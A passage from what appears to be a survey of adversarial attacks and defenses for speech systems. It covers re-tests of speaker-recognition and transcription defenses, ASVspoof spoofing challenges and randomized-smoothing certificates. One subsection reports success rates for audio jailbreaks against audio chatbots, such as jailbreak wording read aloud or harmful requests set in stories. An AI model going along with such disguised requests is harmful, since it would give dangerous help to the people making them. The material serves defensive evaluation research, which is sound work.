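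In later tests by Prescott and colleagues, BPDA made neural codecs look stronger than they were. That result doesn't necessarily apply to MP3 or Opus, which work differently, but it makes a weak attack the more likely explanation for the extra 18 to 20 decibels.

### Feature compression with adversarial training

Chen and colleagues also combined several transformations with adversarial training, using a second model that identifies 251 speakers. The table gives accuracies on 2,887 recordings when the attacker knew the whole defense:

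| Test | Adversarial training alone | With average smoothing | With random noise | With feature compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 95.67% | 93.59% | 95.57% | 97.81% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 53.83% | 43.12% | 59.22% | 85.50% |
| FAKEBOB | 85.63% | 83.55% | 94.69% | 98.08% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 0.03% | 39.80% | 39.94% |

Adding a second defense did not always help, since smoothing made adversarial training worse. Feature compression did best, but the team had invented it, so in this part of the study they were testing their own defense.

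In the table, the attack averaged over 50 random draws at each step. With 275 draws and smaller steps, it reduced accuracy with feature compression to 60.62% on a sample of 1,000 recordings. Accuracy with adversarial training alone fell to 47.0% under the attack settings that worked best against it. This shrank feature compression's advantage from about 32 percentage points to 14. The stronger attack on feature compression needed 27,500 passes through the model per recording instead of 100. A Carlini–Wagner attack at high confidence succeeded almost every time, but with much louder noise.

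Lan and colleagues had left open whether defenses for speaker recognition can stop signal-processing attacks. The Kenansville row provides a partial answer, for one such attack. Adversarial training on gradient-based examples did nothing against it. Training on Kenansville examples didn't help either, and it significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

### The record of temporal-dependency detection

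Several teams have re-tested a detector for speech recognition that Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, usually half, and compares the result with the same portion of the full transcript. For ordinary speech the two should nearly match. The full transcript of one attacked recording was "this is an adversarial example", but the transcript of its first half was "thes on adequate".

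Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector had an AUROC of 0.936 on one collection of recordings and 0.930 on another. Yang and colleagues then designed three adaptive attacks and ran them on 50 recordings from each collection. One succeeded 2% of the time and another failed completely. The third took the detector's cut point into account, with these AUROCs:

| Part the detector transcribes | Attacker prepares for the first half | Attacker prepares for three possible cuts |
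|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.607 | 0.665 |
| First two thirds | 0.957 | 0.653 |
| Random, 20% to 80% | 0.889 | 0.785 |

An attacker who correctly guessed where the detector would cut the recording brought it close to chance. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the results for a random cut and concluded that it made the detector robust. In the same paper, they ran adaptive attacks on three defenses adapted from work on images (rounding, smoothing and a lower sampling rate) and succeeded on 90% to 100% of recordings. The detector may have been harder to attack, but the difference could also arise because they had more reason to break the other defenses.

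Tramèr and colleagues attacked the random version in their 2020 study of 13 defenses. Every altered recording produced the phrase they wanted and passed the detector. The median size of the change was 46, compared with 41 for a system with no detector, a difference of about one decibel.

The researchers who re-tested the defense used an attack very similar to one that Yang and colleagues had already tried. They suspected a mistake in the earlier implementation, because it sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change to the audio. They could not check, since Yang and colleagues had not released the attack code.

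Two other re-tests had similar results but are harder to interpret. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) used their signal-processing attack without adapting it to the detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.527 on 266 attacked and 534 ordinary recordings. They had excluded the 20% of attacked recordings that produced no transcript. The detector would have passed these as consistent, so including them would probably have lowered its score. However, they used Google's speech recognition service, while Yang and colleagues had measured 0.936 on DeepSpeech. They don't report how well the detector caught the original attack on Google's system, so some of the drop could come from the change of system.

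Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, designed an attack against this kind of detector and tested it on another model, Wav2letter+. The detector's AUROC was 0.524 with a cut at the halfway point. It was higher at some other cuts and reached 0.885 with a cut at two thirds and a different way of comparing transcripts. Their halfway-point figures for the older attack are identical to those that Yang and colleagues published for DeepSpeech, so they probably did not measure them again on Wav2letter+. Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, also reported attacks that get past the detector.

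Tramèr and colleagues' result is the most damaging of these because it covers the random version, produces a chosen phrase and requires almost nothing of the attacker. By 2021, Hussain and colleagues described temporal-dependency detection as ineffective.

Researchers still use the detector as a baseline. In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues ran it on 12 versions of four speech recognition models against two non-adaptive attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and one that hides its changes beneath louder sounds. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, and it beat their own precision-switching detector on eight of the 12 versions. They left out recordings of one or two words, on which the baseline detector fails completely.

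Both sets of results can be right, since the detector catches attackers who don't know about it and misses those who do. If defenses were judged by how many attacks they can stop, the 2026 experiment would add one to the detector's count, even though Tramèr and colleagues had evaded it every time six years earlier.

### AudioPure and noise against voice cloning

AudioPure, the diffusion purifier, first appeared in 2023 with tests on short spoken commands. Bai and colleagues re-tested it on speaker verification in 2026. They were proposing a rival purifier, so they had some reason to want AudioPure to do badly, but it held up much better than plain random noise against an attacker who knew about the defense. However, their attack may have been too weak to settle the matter.

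Another re-test used AudioPure as an attacker would, to remove the noise that protects recordings against voice cloning. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three protection methods against six cloning methods. The attacker can obtain only protected recordings and doesn't know which protection the speaker used, but cleans the audio before cloning the voice.

Existing purifiers, including AudioPure, removed much of the protection, but they also blurred the differences between speakers, which made the cloned voices less accurate. Fan and colleagues added a second stage that repairs some of this damage, and their method overcame the protections more effectively than the existing purifiers. Earlier tests of protective noise had therefore left out an easy step that a determined attacker would take.

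Fan and colleagues also let the protector design noise with full knowledge of their purifier, and found that effective protection was still difficult to achieve. But the protector's search may have missed noise that works, just as a failed attack may miss a weakness in a defense. Because the team had proposed the purifier, this result needs an independent re-test.

### Errors in re-tests

A re-test can overestimate a defense if its attack is weak, or underestimate it if the attack breaks the rules of the threat model. The second error happened in a re-test of an image classification defense called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy copies of an image.

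*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of the report, written by four of the same researchers. The earlier attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change ended up ten times too large for the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two authors, found the bug.

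The defense also failed under the corrected attack. On two standard image collections, accuracy under attack was 11% and 14%, compared with 62% and 48% in the evaluation its authors used. The original error was still serious, because a defense that fails against changes ten times the permitted size may still withstand changes within the limit.

To prevent a repeat, the team used one program to save the finished images and another to measure the changes and run the original defense. Speech researchers could do the same with audio files. A successful attack is easy to verify only if the check covers both the size of the change and the system's output.

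Before attacking the defense, the researchers trained it with its authors' code and roughly reproduced the published results. This guards against an attack that succeeds only because the copy was faulty. The re-test of temporal-dependency detection on Google's system had no such check.

They also used a method by Zimmermann and colleagues to check whether the defense's original evaluation had been strong enough. The method alters the model's final layer so that a harmful change is guaranteed to exist close to every input, then runs the attack. Any failure to find one is therefore due to the attack. The original attack found the harmful change only 60% of the time. A similar test with constant-bit-rate MP3 could show how often BPDA misses harmful changes that exist.

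### Combining attacks recording by recording

If two attacks each succeed on 20% of recordings, an attacker who can use both succeeds on 20% when the attacks work on the same recordings and 40% when they work on entirely different ones. A table with one row per attack would look the same in both cases, and the average success rate would also be the same.

To find the combined rate, let Sᵢ be the set of recordings on which attack i succeeds, and N the total number of recordings. Then

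W = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ| / N

W, the share of recordings on which at least one attack succeeds, is at least as high as the best single attack's success rate and at most the sum of all the rates (or 100%, if the sum is higher). Calculating W exactly requires each attack's result on every recording. W assumes that the attacker can try each attack in turn or work out beforehand which one will succeed. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private, but one who gets a single call to a bank may not be able to.

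The SpeakerGuard results show that a defense can have high average accuracy and still do poorly against one attack. Chen and colleagues ranked the transformations by a score that combines accuracy on ordinary speech with average accuracy over the 22 tests. Random noise did best in the non-adaptive tests, with an average accuracy under attack of about 80%. But its accuracy was only 40.6% under the Kenansville attack, so at most 40.6% of recordings can have been classified correctly in all 22 tests. The true share could be far lower, but it can't be calculated from the published averages.

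The average also depends on which attacks the evaluators chose to repeat. Twelve of the 22 tests used projected gradient descent or a close variant, run for different numbers of steps. Adding more near-duplicates would change the average even if the defense stayed the same, but it would barely change the combined rate if they all succeeded on the same recordings.

For this reason, the combined rate can also show whether a second attack adds anything. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues had two attacks on the image defense, which members of the team had developed separately. On one collection, accuracy was 11.3% under the first and 13.8% under the second. The defense classified 10.9% of images correctly under both attacks, compared with about 1.6% if the attacks had succeeded independently. The second attack therefore succeeded on almost none of the images that had survived the first.

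Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite with another image defense. Repeated runs of projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy to 7%, and adding more steps did not lower it further. They then tried an attack with a different search method on the images that the model still classified correctly, and accuracy fell to zero after a few repetitions.

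## Common benchmarks and tests with unseen attacks

Researchers can prevent a defense's developers from choosing the attacks it is tested against in two ways. They can agree to test every defense on the same fixed suite of attacks, such as SpeakerGuard, the platform for re-testing speaker recognition defenses. Or an organizer can hide some attacks until the defenses are finished, so that nobody can design a defense around them. The best-known hidden tests are the ASVspoof challenges, which concern fake voices.

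### A fixed suite for audio language models

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (May 2026) tested ten chatbots on the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The researchers took the requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of text prompts, and turned them into speech with a synthesizer. They ran five attacks against two defenses that leave the chatbot unchanged. VoiceShield is a separate classifier that screens the audio first, and the defensive prompt is a standing safety instruction to the chatbot.

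The table gives attack success rates, except in the last row:

| Attack | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak wording read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request set in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied voice, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
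| Varied sound processing, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| *Harmless requests refused* | *17.1%* | *30.7%* | *46.1%* |

VoiceShield did better against jailbreak text read aloud, and the defensive prompt did better against the other four attacks. Testing only the first attack would have given the wrong ranking for the other four.

The defensive prompt got better results, but with it the chatbots refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The effect on response time is harder to judge. VoiceShield takes 0.136 seconds to screen a request. For requests that all ten chatbots answered, it raised the average time from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds. For requests that all ten refused, it cut the average from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the chatbot. The defensive prompt seems to save time even on answered requests, with an average of 4.45 seconds, but all ten chatbots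 answered only two of the 200 requests with it, compared with 14 with VoiceShield and 23 without a defense.

The attacks in the table also require different amounts of effort. For the last two, the researchers made 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked. An average success rate as low as 3% per try could produce the 45.8%. This attack took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for setting the request in a story.

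The published "attack average" of 24.5% without a defense is too low because it includes the plain requests. The five attacks alone average 28.0%, falling to 19.0% with VoiceShield and 7.7% with the defensive prompt. The researchers have so far run the suite on only these two defenses, although the survey describes others, including SARSteer. They did not adapt any attack to either defense.

### Known and unknown attacks in ASVspoof

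ASVspoof (automatic speaker verification spoofing) is a series of challenges, held since 2015, in which teams build detectors for fake speech. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) names three major forms of attack: synthetic speech, converted speech (one person's voice made to sound like another's) and replayed recordings. Unlike most adversarial examples, these attacks contain no small change for a purifier to remove.

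The organizers give teams training data for building a detector and development data for checking it, then score the detector on separate evaluation data. An attack is known if it appears in the training or development data, and unknown if it appears only in the evaluation data. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) gives the number of attack types in two early editions. The 2015 edition had five in training and ten in evaluation. The 2017 edition, which covered replayed speech, had three in training, ten in development and 57 in evaluation.

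ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, had eight attacks in training, eight others in development and 16 others in evaluation. The speakers were different in each part too. Three papers titled *ASVspoof 5* describe the challenge: a summary by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), an account of the recordings by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) and an analysis of the results by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026). The organizers and outside contributors prepared the attacks in stages:

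1. One group of contributors built eight speech synthesizers, which produced the training attacks.
2. The organizers trained stand-in detectors on those fakes.
3. A second group built other synthesis and voice conversion systems. They could submit their fakes to the stand-in detectors and to a stand-in verification system, and tune the attacks to fool them.
4. The tuned systems produced the development and evaluation attacks. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also had an adversarial filter, which alters the fake recording to mislead a detector, a verification system or both.

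According to the attack list in the 2024 summary, seven of the 16 unknown attacks build on attacks from the development data, so teams that had studied that data had already seen similar ones. One, for example, uses a synthesizer from the development data but changes the final stage, which produces the waveform.

### Results of ASVspoof 5

The organizers ran two existing detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, as baselines. AASIST had an equal error rate of 17.83% on the development attacks and 29.12% on the evaluation attacks. RawNet2's rates were 29.49% and 36.04%. Neither detector had trained on the attacks in either set, so these figures don't compare seen attacks with unseen ones. The organizers had also compressed part of the evaluation data with MP3, telephone and other codecs, so the different attacks may explain only part of the increase.

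Fifty-three teams took part in the challenge. The best equal error rate was 8.61% among teams that trained their detectors only on the supplied data, and 2.59% among teams allowed to start from large pretrained speech models.

Older attacks were sometimes harder to detect than newer ones. Teams using only the supplied data had the most trouble with MaryTTS, an old system that splices together pieces of recorded speech, and the least trouble with two recent voice-cloning systems. With pretrained models, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect, and a voice-cloning system called YourTTS was the hardest. None of the top three detectors in the supplied-data contest was best against every attack, and their order sometimes reversed from one attack to another.

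The 2.59% figure also assumes a threshold that nobody could have set in advance. The organizers ranked detectors by a cost in which rejecting genuine speech counts for almost twice as much as accepting fakes:

cost = 1.90 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The organizers ranked detectors using whichever threshold gave the lowest cost on the evaluation data, which requires knowing the right answers. They also computed the cost at a preset threshold of −log(1.90), or about −0.64. The winning detector with pretrained models gave scores between 0 and 1, so at the preset threshold it accepted every recording, including the fakes, and its cost rose from 0.075 to 1.00. The third-placed team had adjusted its scores to suit a preset threshold, and its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138.

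The rules encouraged this adjustment but did not require it. In the 2026 analysis, Wang and colleagues largely corrected the winner's scores with a simple formula. The detector could tell genuine speech from fakes very well, but with the preset threshold it would have stopped none of the 16 attacks.

### Adversarial filters

ASVspoof 5 was the first edition to include adversarial attacks. The organizers used two filters: Malafide, which targets fake-speech detectors, and Malacopula, which targets speaker verification. The table shows equal error rates from the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues for the organizers' verification system and AASIST, each tested on three fake voices with and without a filter. The verification system's rate for ordinary impostors was 5.22%.

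| Fake voice | Filter | Verification system | AASIST detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS (synthesis) | None | 44.64% | 16.44% |
| ZMM-TTS (synthesis) | Malafide | 34.28% | 50.02% |
| DiffVC (conversion) | None | 9.96% | 21.01% |
| DiffVC (conversion) | Malacopula | 29.30% | 19.50% |
| ToucanTTS variant (synthesis) | None | 27.52% | 17.63% |
| ToucanTTS variant (synthesis) | Malacopula | 37.14% | 27.48% |

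Malafide made AASIST no better than guessing, but it also made the fake voice less likely to pass the verification system. Malacopula almost tripled the verification system's error rate on DiffVC, while AASIST's error rate fell slightly. On the ToucanTTS variant, Malacopula raised both error rates. Anyone claiming that a system resists Malacopula therefore has to specify which part of the system resists it and for which fake voice.

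The teams' detectors, especially those with pretrained models, did better than the baselines, though adversarial attacks were generally still harder to detect than ordinary fakes. Results since then have varied. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), six of the seven adversarial attacks were among those that most confused a combined verification and detection system. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that its own detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes for 15 of the 16 attacks, including attacks with both filters.

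### Seen and unseen voice-cloning systems

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, compared known and unknown attacks more directly. They took 20 minutes of genuine speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and trained three open-source voice-cloning systems on it. Each system then produced 20 minutes of fake speech per speaker. They trained a detector on 30 of the speakers, used ten for development and tested it on the remaining ten. These are its equal error rates:

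| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Same three cloning systems, new speakers | 0.83% |
| Same, with background noise | 16.24% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access track | 3.48% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | 4.59% |
| Eight other synthesis systems | 24.84% |

The detector handled new speakers almost perfectly but did badly on the eight new synthesis systems. Hong and colleagues conclude that it had mostly memorized patterns specific to the attacks it was trained on.

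That may be right, but the test of the new systems was small. It had 157 genuine and 169 fake clips, or about 21 fakes per system. Treating the fakes as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 18% to 31% for the error rate, which is still far above 0.83%. The clips came mainly from closed or demonstration-only systems, so they may also have differed from the training data in recording quality. The noise result shows how much recording conditions can matter. (Adding noisy examples to the training data brought that rate down to 2.55%.)

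The ASVspoof 2021 results show that an attack's absence from training does not by itself make it hard to detect. Hong and colleagues present these results as a test of moving from Mandarin to English, but the fakes also came from systems outside the training data, and the detector's error rate stayed below 5%. Hong and colleagues found that many of the failures involved recent diffusion-based synthesizers, whose speech has more natural rhythm and breathing.

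The team also tested whether the cloned voices could pass speaker verification. With a threshold set to accept one ordinary impostor in 10,000, the verification system accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the fakes from the three cloning systems. It gave only partial protection even though nobody had optimized the clones against it. The abstract refers to "commercial" verification systems, but the method section describes a standard research design, ECAPA-TDNN, that the team trained on a public dataset. The rates suggest that products of this type may be vulnerable, but they don't measure how any particular bank's system would perform.

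The challenge detectors had similar trouble outside their own benchmark. Four of the top five teams with pretrained models agreed to run their detectors on five other collections. Their equal error rates were between 3.30% and 4.33% on a sample from ASVspoof 5, but 19 of the 20 results on the other collections were above 10%. Even the fakes from 2015, made with much older technology, produced rates of 10.4% to 12.3%. Because the recordings differed as well as the attacks, it is again hard to say how much of the increase came from new attacks.

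### One error rate for each type of attack

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), sets out how to report tests like these for voices, fingerprints and other biometrics. It groups attack instruments into "species", meaning instruments made by the same method but imitating different people. Fake voices of 50 people, all made by one cloning system and played to a microphone, would be one species.

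A tester computes a separate error rate for each species s:

APCER(s) = fakes of species s accepted as genuine / fakes of species s presented

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. To summarize results for several attack species, the tester reports the highest rate, not the average, among species within a stated attack potential. Attack potential measures the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

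ISO/IEC give an example with ten species, each presented 100 times. One detector catches every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Another catches 85% of the fakes from every species. The first has the better average and could list nine attacks it resists. But its error rate on its worst species is 100%, compared with 15% for the second, and an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. If something else prevents attackers from using that species, the first detector is better.

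ASVspoof's pooled error rates can hide such differences. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had a pooled equal error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but its rates for single attacks ranged from 0.48% to 7.74%. Even these single-attack rates don't fully meet the standard, because each is calculated at a different threshold, while a detector in use has to apply one threshold to all attacks.

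The standard also keeps mistakes on genuine users separate from missed attacks. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) describes a detector that was nearly perfect on every ASVspoof 5 attack but did much worse overall because it misjudged compressed genuine recordings. A list of defendable attacks would have shown 16 successes. (The paper attributes the problem to compression of the genuine audio alone, whereas the organizers say they compressed both kinds.)

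A tester who follows the standard can claim only that one system had a given error rate against the species of attack instrument tested, under the conditions of the test. ISO/IEC warn that it may be impossible to assemble a representative set of species, so the rates do not apply to species outside the test. Another laboratory may get different rates even with the same species, because a more skilled tester may make better fakes. An error rate above zero proves that the instrument can work, but not how often it would work for someone else.

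The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, which for speech means the microphone. It includes a fake voice played to a phone but not one fed directly into the telephone line. The verification track of ASVspoof 5 assumes the second kind of attack, so its results could be reported in the standard's format, but its tests would not count as tests under the standard.

### Aging, tuning and attacks aimed at nobody

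After the challenge, the organizers released the ASVspoof 5 recordings for anyone to use, so developers can now study the evaluation attacks even if they leave them out of training. In November 2026, the paper on *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reported an equal error rate of 0.14%, compared with the winning 2.59% in 2024. Much of that improvement may be real, but a test with so few errors left can no longer distinguish between good detectors. The test also contains no attacks from synthesizers that appeared after the organizers finished it.

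Teams could tune to the hidden attacks even during the challenge. In the first phase, they could submit up to four times a day and see their results on part of the evaluation data, so a team could try many settings and keep the ones that happened to suit the hidden attacks without learning what those attacks were. In the final phase, each team had only one attempt at the whole set. Fixed suites are even easier to tune to, because everyone knows the attacks from the start.

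A detector can also do well by using differences between genuine and fake recordings that come from how the benchmark was built rather than how synthetic voices sound. Some earlier ASVspoof collections had such differences. For ASVspoof 5, the organizers evened out the peak volume, the silence at either end and the overall length. They checked that a detector could learn almost nothing from these cues, but there may be other cues that nobody has noticed.

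*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists ASVspoof 5's partly undisclosed attack methods as a limitation because they make results harder to reproduce. The organizers share their attack-generation protocols only on request, for ethical reasons.

Keeping the attacks hidden from the defenders also meant that contributors could tune their fakes only against stand-in detectors, which included versions of AASIST and RawNet2. This may be one reason those two designs did so badly as baselines. Nobody could tune an attack against the detectors that teams submitted, so ASVspoof 5 was a non-adaptive test of those detectors. It measured how well they handled voices their designers had not prepared for. An adaptive test would require another round in which contributors receive the finished detectors and attack each one separately.

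## Mathematical proofs of resistance

Tests can show only that "a specific attack was unable to find" a harmful change to a given recording, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the system's output. The proof holds however an attacker searches for such a change, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

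Suppose a system identifies the speaker correctly in 80 of 100 recordings, and a proof shows that no change below a certain size would alter those 80 answers. An attacker limited to such changes can cause errors in at most the other 20, whatever method they use. Tests can't establish this upper limit on the number of errors.

### Randomized smoothing

Exact methods can check a small network for every possible change, but they don't scale to the networks used for speech. Nearly all certificates for speech systems rely instead on randomized smoothing, which works with a network of any size or design:

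1. Make many copies of the recording and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ at every point, to each copy.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Return the output that the most copies produced.

These steps create a new system, and the proof applies to that system rather than to the original model.

Suppose a model either accepts or rejects a recording x, and accepts a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. An attacker adds a change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ is its ℓ2 length, so the noisy copies are now scattered around x + δ instead of x. If δ is small compared with the noise, the two sets of copies overlap so much that the model must accept them at similar rates.

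Cohen and colleagues work out how far the probability of acceptance can fall. Among all models that accept the original copies with probability p, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that the attacker's change pushes the copies straight towards it. For that model, the probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. "Accept" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever

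‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Every other model with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without further information about the network. It is also the largest guarantee possible from p alone, because for any longer change, some model with the same p would fail. The formula works for more than two outputs if p is the probability of the most common output and all the others count as a single alternative.

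Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so researchers run the model on n noisy copies of the recording and calculate a lower confidence limit on p. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1% per recording. At that setting, the limit is 0.001^(1/n) even if the model gives the same output for all n copies. With 10,000 copies the limit is 0.9993, which caps the radius at 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap to only 3.8σ.

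### Why the radii are small

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.01 × 1.28, or about 0.0128. One second of audio has 16,000 points, so if the change is spread evenly, the certificate covers 0.0128/√16,000, or about 0.0001 per point on a scale of −1 to 1. Several of the tests described earlier allowed a change of 0.005 at every point, which has a length of about 0.63, or 49 times the certified radius.

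The smoothing noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In this example, its typical length is 1.26, about 99 times the radius. The model can tolerate this noise because a random direction is rarely harmful, whereas an attacker deliberately chooses a harmful one.

Even if the system gives the same output for all 10,000 noisy copies of a one-second recording, the largest certified change is about 32 decibels quieter than the smoothing noise. Carlini and Wagner's changes were on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording. Certifying a system against changes of that size would therefore require noise roughly as loud as the speech. This comparison is approximate because Carlini and Wagner measured peak levels. At a fixed noise level, the largest certified change becomes 10 decibels quieter when the recording is ten times as long.

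A proof based on ℓ2 distance also guarantees resistance when the limit is on the largest change at any point, but only up to the limit of about 0.0001 calculated above. Joshi and colleagues found in tests that smoothing also protected speaker recognition well when they measured changes by the largest change at any point, but the proof doesn't cover that result.

### Certificates for speakers and keywords

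Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) certified speaker identification in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. They knew of no earlier proofs for speaker recognition, although *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) had included a case study with a certified speaker classifier. Speaker identification systems usually compare voiceprints instead of choosing from a fixed list of outputs, so Korzh and colleagues averaged the voiceprints of noisy copies of a recording. They proved a limit on how far a change to the recording could move that average toward the second-closest enrolled speaker.

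In the standard setup, the system had to match three-second recordings to one of 1,118 enrolled speakers. Without smoothing, the two models tested were right 95.0% and 88.3% of the time. With smoothing at σ = 0.01, the certified radii were at most a few thousandths. A radius of 0.004 covers a change of about 0.00002 at every point in the recording. A change of 0.002 at every point, the limit in several tests of speaker identification, would be about 110 times that radius.

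These certificates are less certain than they first appear, because the method computes an interval for the distance to every enrolled speaker, and each interval has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Under Korzh and colleagues' formula, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1119, or about 67%. The real chance is probably much lower, because the intervals are conservative. Setting a lower chance of error for each interval would also barely reduce the certified accuracy, which hardly changed when Korzh and colleagues varied this setting.

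Korzh and colleagues also attacked the smoothed system, and it withstood much larger changes than they could certify. They warn that stronger attacks exist, so the system's true resistance lies between the two results. The method can't certify verification, the task a bank would care about most, because it needs at least two enrolled speakers to compare. Computing a certificate took about 30 seconds with one model and 120 with the other.

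In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a model on a simpler task, sorting one-second clips into 12 classes of spoken keywords. Certified accuracy here is the share of clips that the smoothed model classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| Noise (σ) | Certified accuracy | Median radius | Level of a change that long, relative to the speech |
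|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.008 | −84.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 0.016 | −78.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 0.032 | −71.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.064 | −65.9 dB |

All four median radii equal the cap for 10,000 copies, so the number of copies, not the model, limited them. Accuracy barely changed as the noise grew, and louder noise would probably have produced larger radii. Still, an attack in *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) caused errors on 99.2% of test recordings with noise as much as 57 decibels quieter than the speech. The attack targeted a different task, but a change at that level would be outside every median radius in the table.

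Park and colleagues mainly studied how easily readers can misunderstand a radius. The same radius of 0.008 was 84 decibels below the keywords but 91 decibels below a set of environmental sounds, because the environmental clips were five times as long. What a radius means also depends on where the defender adds the noise. Adding noise to the features gives a guarantee about changes to the features, which can't be converted directly into a guarantee about the audio. On the environmental sounds, certified accuracy was 68.42% for features and 65.53% for waveforms, but the higher figure doesn't show that the system is harder to attack with sound.

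### Why transcripts are harder

Smoothing needs one output to win a clear majority. A keyword model has only a few possible outputs, but the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the length of the recording. Olivier and Raj (2021) report in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts. They therefore aligned the transcripts and took a separate vote on each word, usually with 16 copies.

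They also proved a guarantee by reducing transcription to the yes-or-no question of whether the word error rate, measured against a chosen sentence, is below some threshold k. If the answer is yes for a noisy copy with probability at least p, it remains yes for more than half of the noisy copies after any change shorter than the two-class radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

The guarantee has two weaknesses. It covers the transcripts of individual noisy copies, not the final transcript that the word-by-word vote produces. It also allows any error below the threshold k. If k is 30%, "unlock the front door" still counts as close enough to "lock the front door".

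Olivier and Raj never computed a certificate for a recording. That would have required running the model tens of thousands of times per sentence, which they call "computationally infeasible" for a large speech recognition model. Their evidence that the defense works comes entirely from attacks, which they adapted to the defense. Without the defense, an attacker could get a chosen phrase transcribed by adding noise 27 decibels quieter than the speech. With the strongest trained version, the attacker needed louder noise, only 8 decibels below the speech, which is clearly audible.

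Attacks that aimed for any error were more successful. With noise 35 decibels below the speech, the defended model's word error rate was 34%, up from 14% on ordinary speech. Without the defense, the rate under attack was 63%. Olivier and Raj consider noise hard to hear when it is more than 20 to 25 decibels below the speech, so their claim that the defense is robust to all inaudible attacks doesn't hold for attacks of this kind.

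Later papers describe the result differently. Korzh and colleagues write that smoothing can "theoretically" certify speech recognition, which is accurate. Park and colleagues list Olivier and Raj's paper as certified work, and another 2026 paper credits it with certifying transcripts. The last two descriptions would lead a reader to think that a proof covered results that came from tests.

### A certificate and a test for the same agent

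In the other 2026 paper, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) defend a voice agent that listens and talks at the same time. Because the agent has countless possible outputs, they sort its replies into nine types and certify only the type of each reply.

The defense has two versions. The version meant for use is trained on noisy examples but runs without added noise, so it has no certificate. Attackers who knew the defense could force a chosen reply 8.3% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the undefended agent. The certified version runs the agent on 1,000 noisy copies of its internal representation of the sound. It certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5, and the number of copies capped the radius at 0.616.

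To translate that radius into sound, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated how much the agent's encoder magnifies small changes. By this estimate, the certificate covers only changes at least about 26 decibels below the level at which the speech stops masking them. The attacks ranged from 20 decibels below that level to the level itself, so, as they acknowledge, the certificate covered "none of the demonstrated attacks". The 26-decibel figure isn't part of the proof, because it depends on an estimate.

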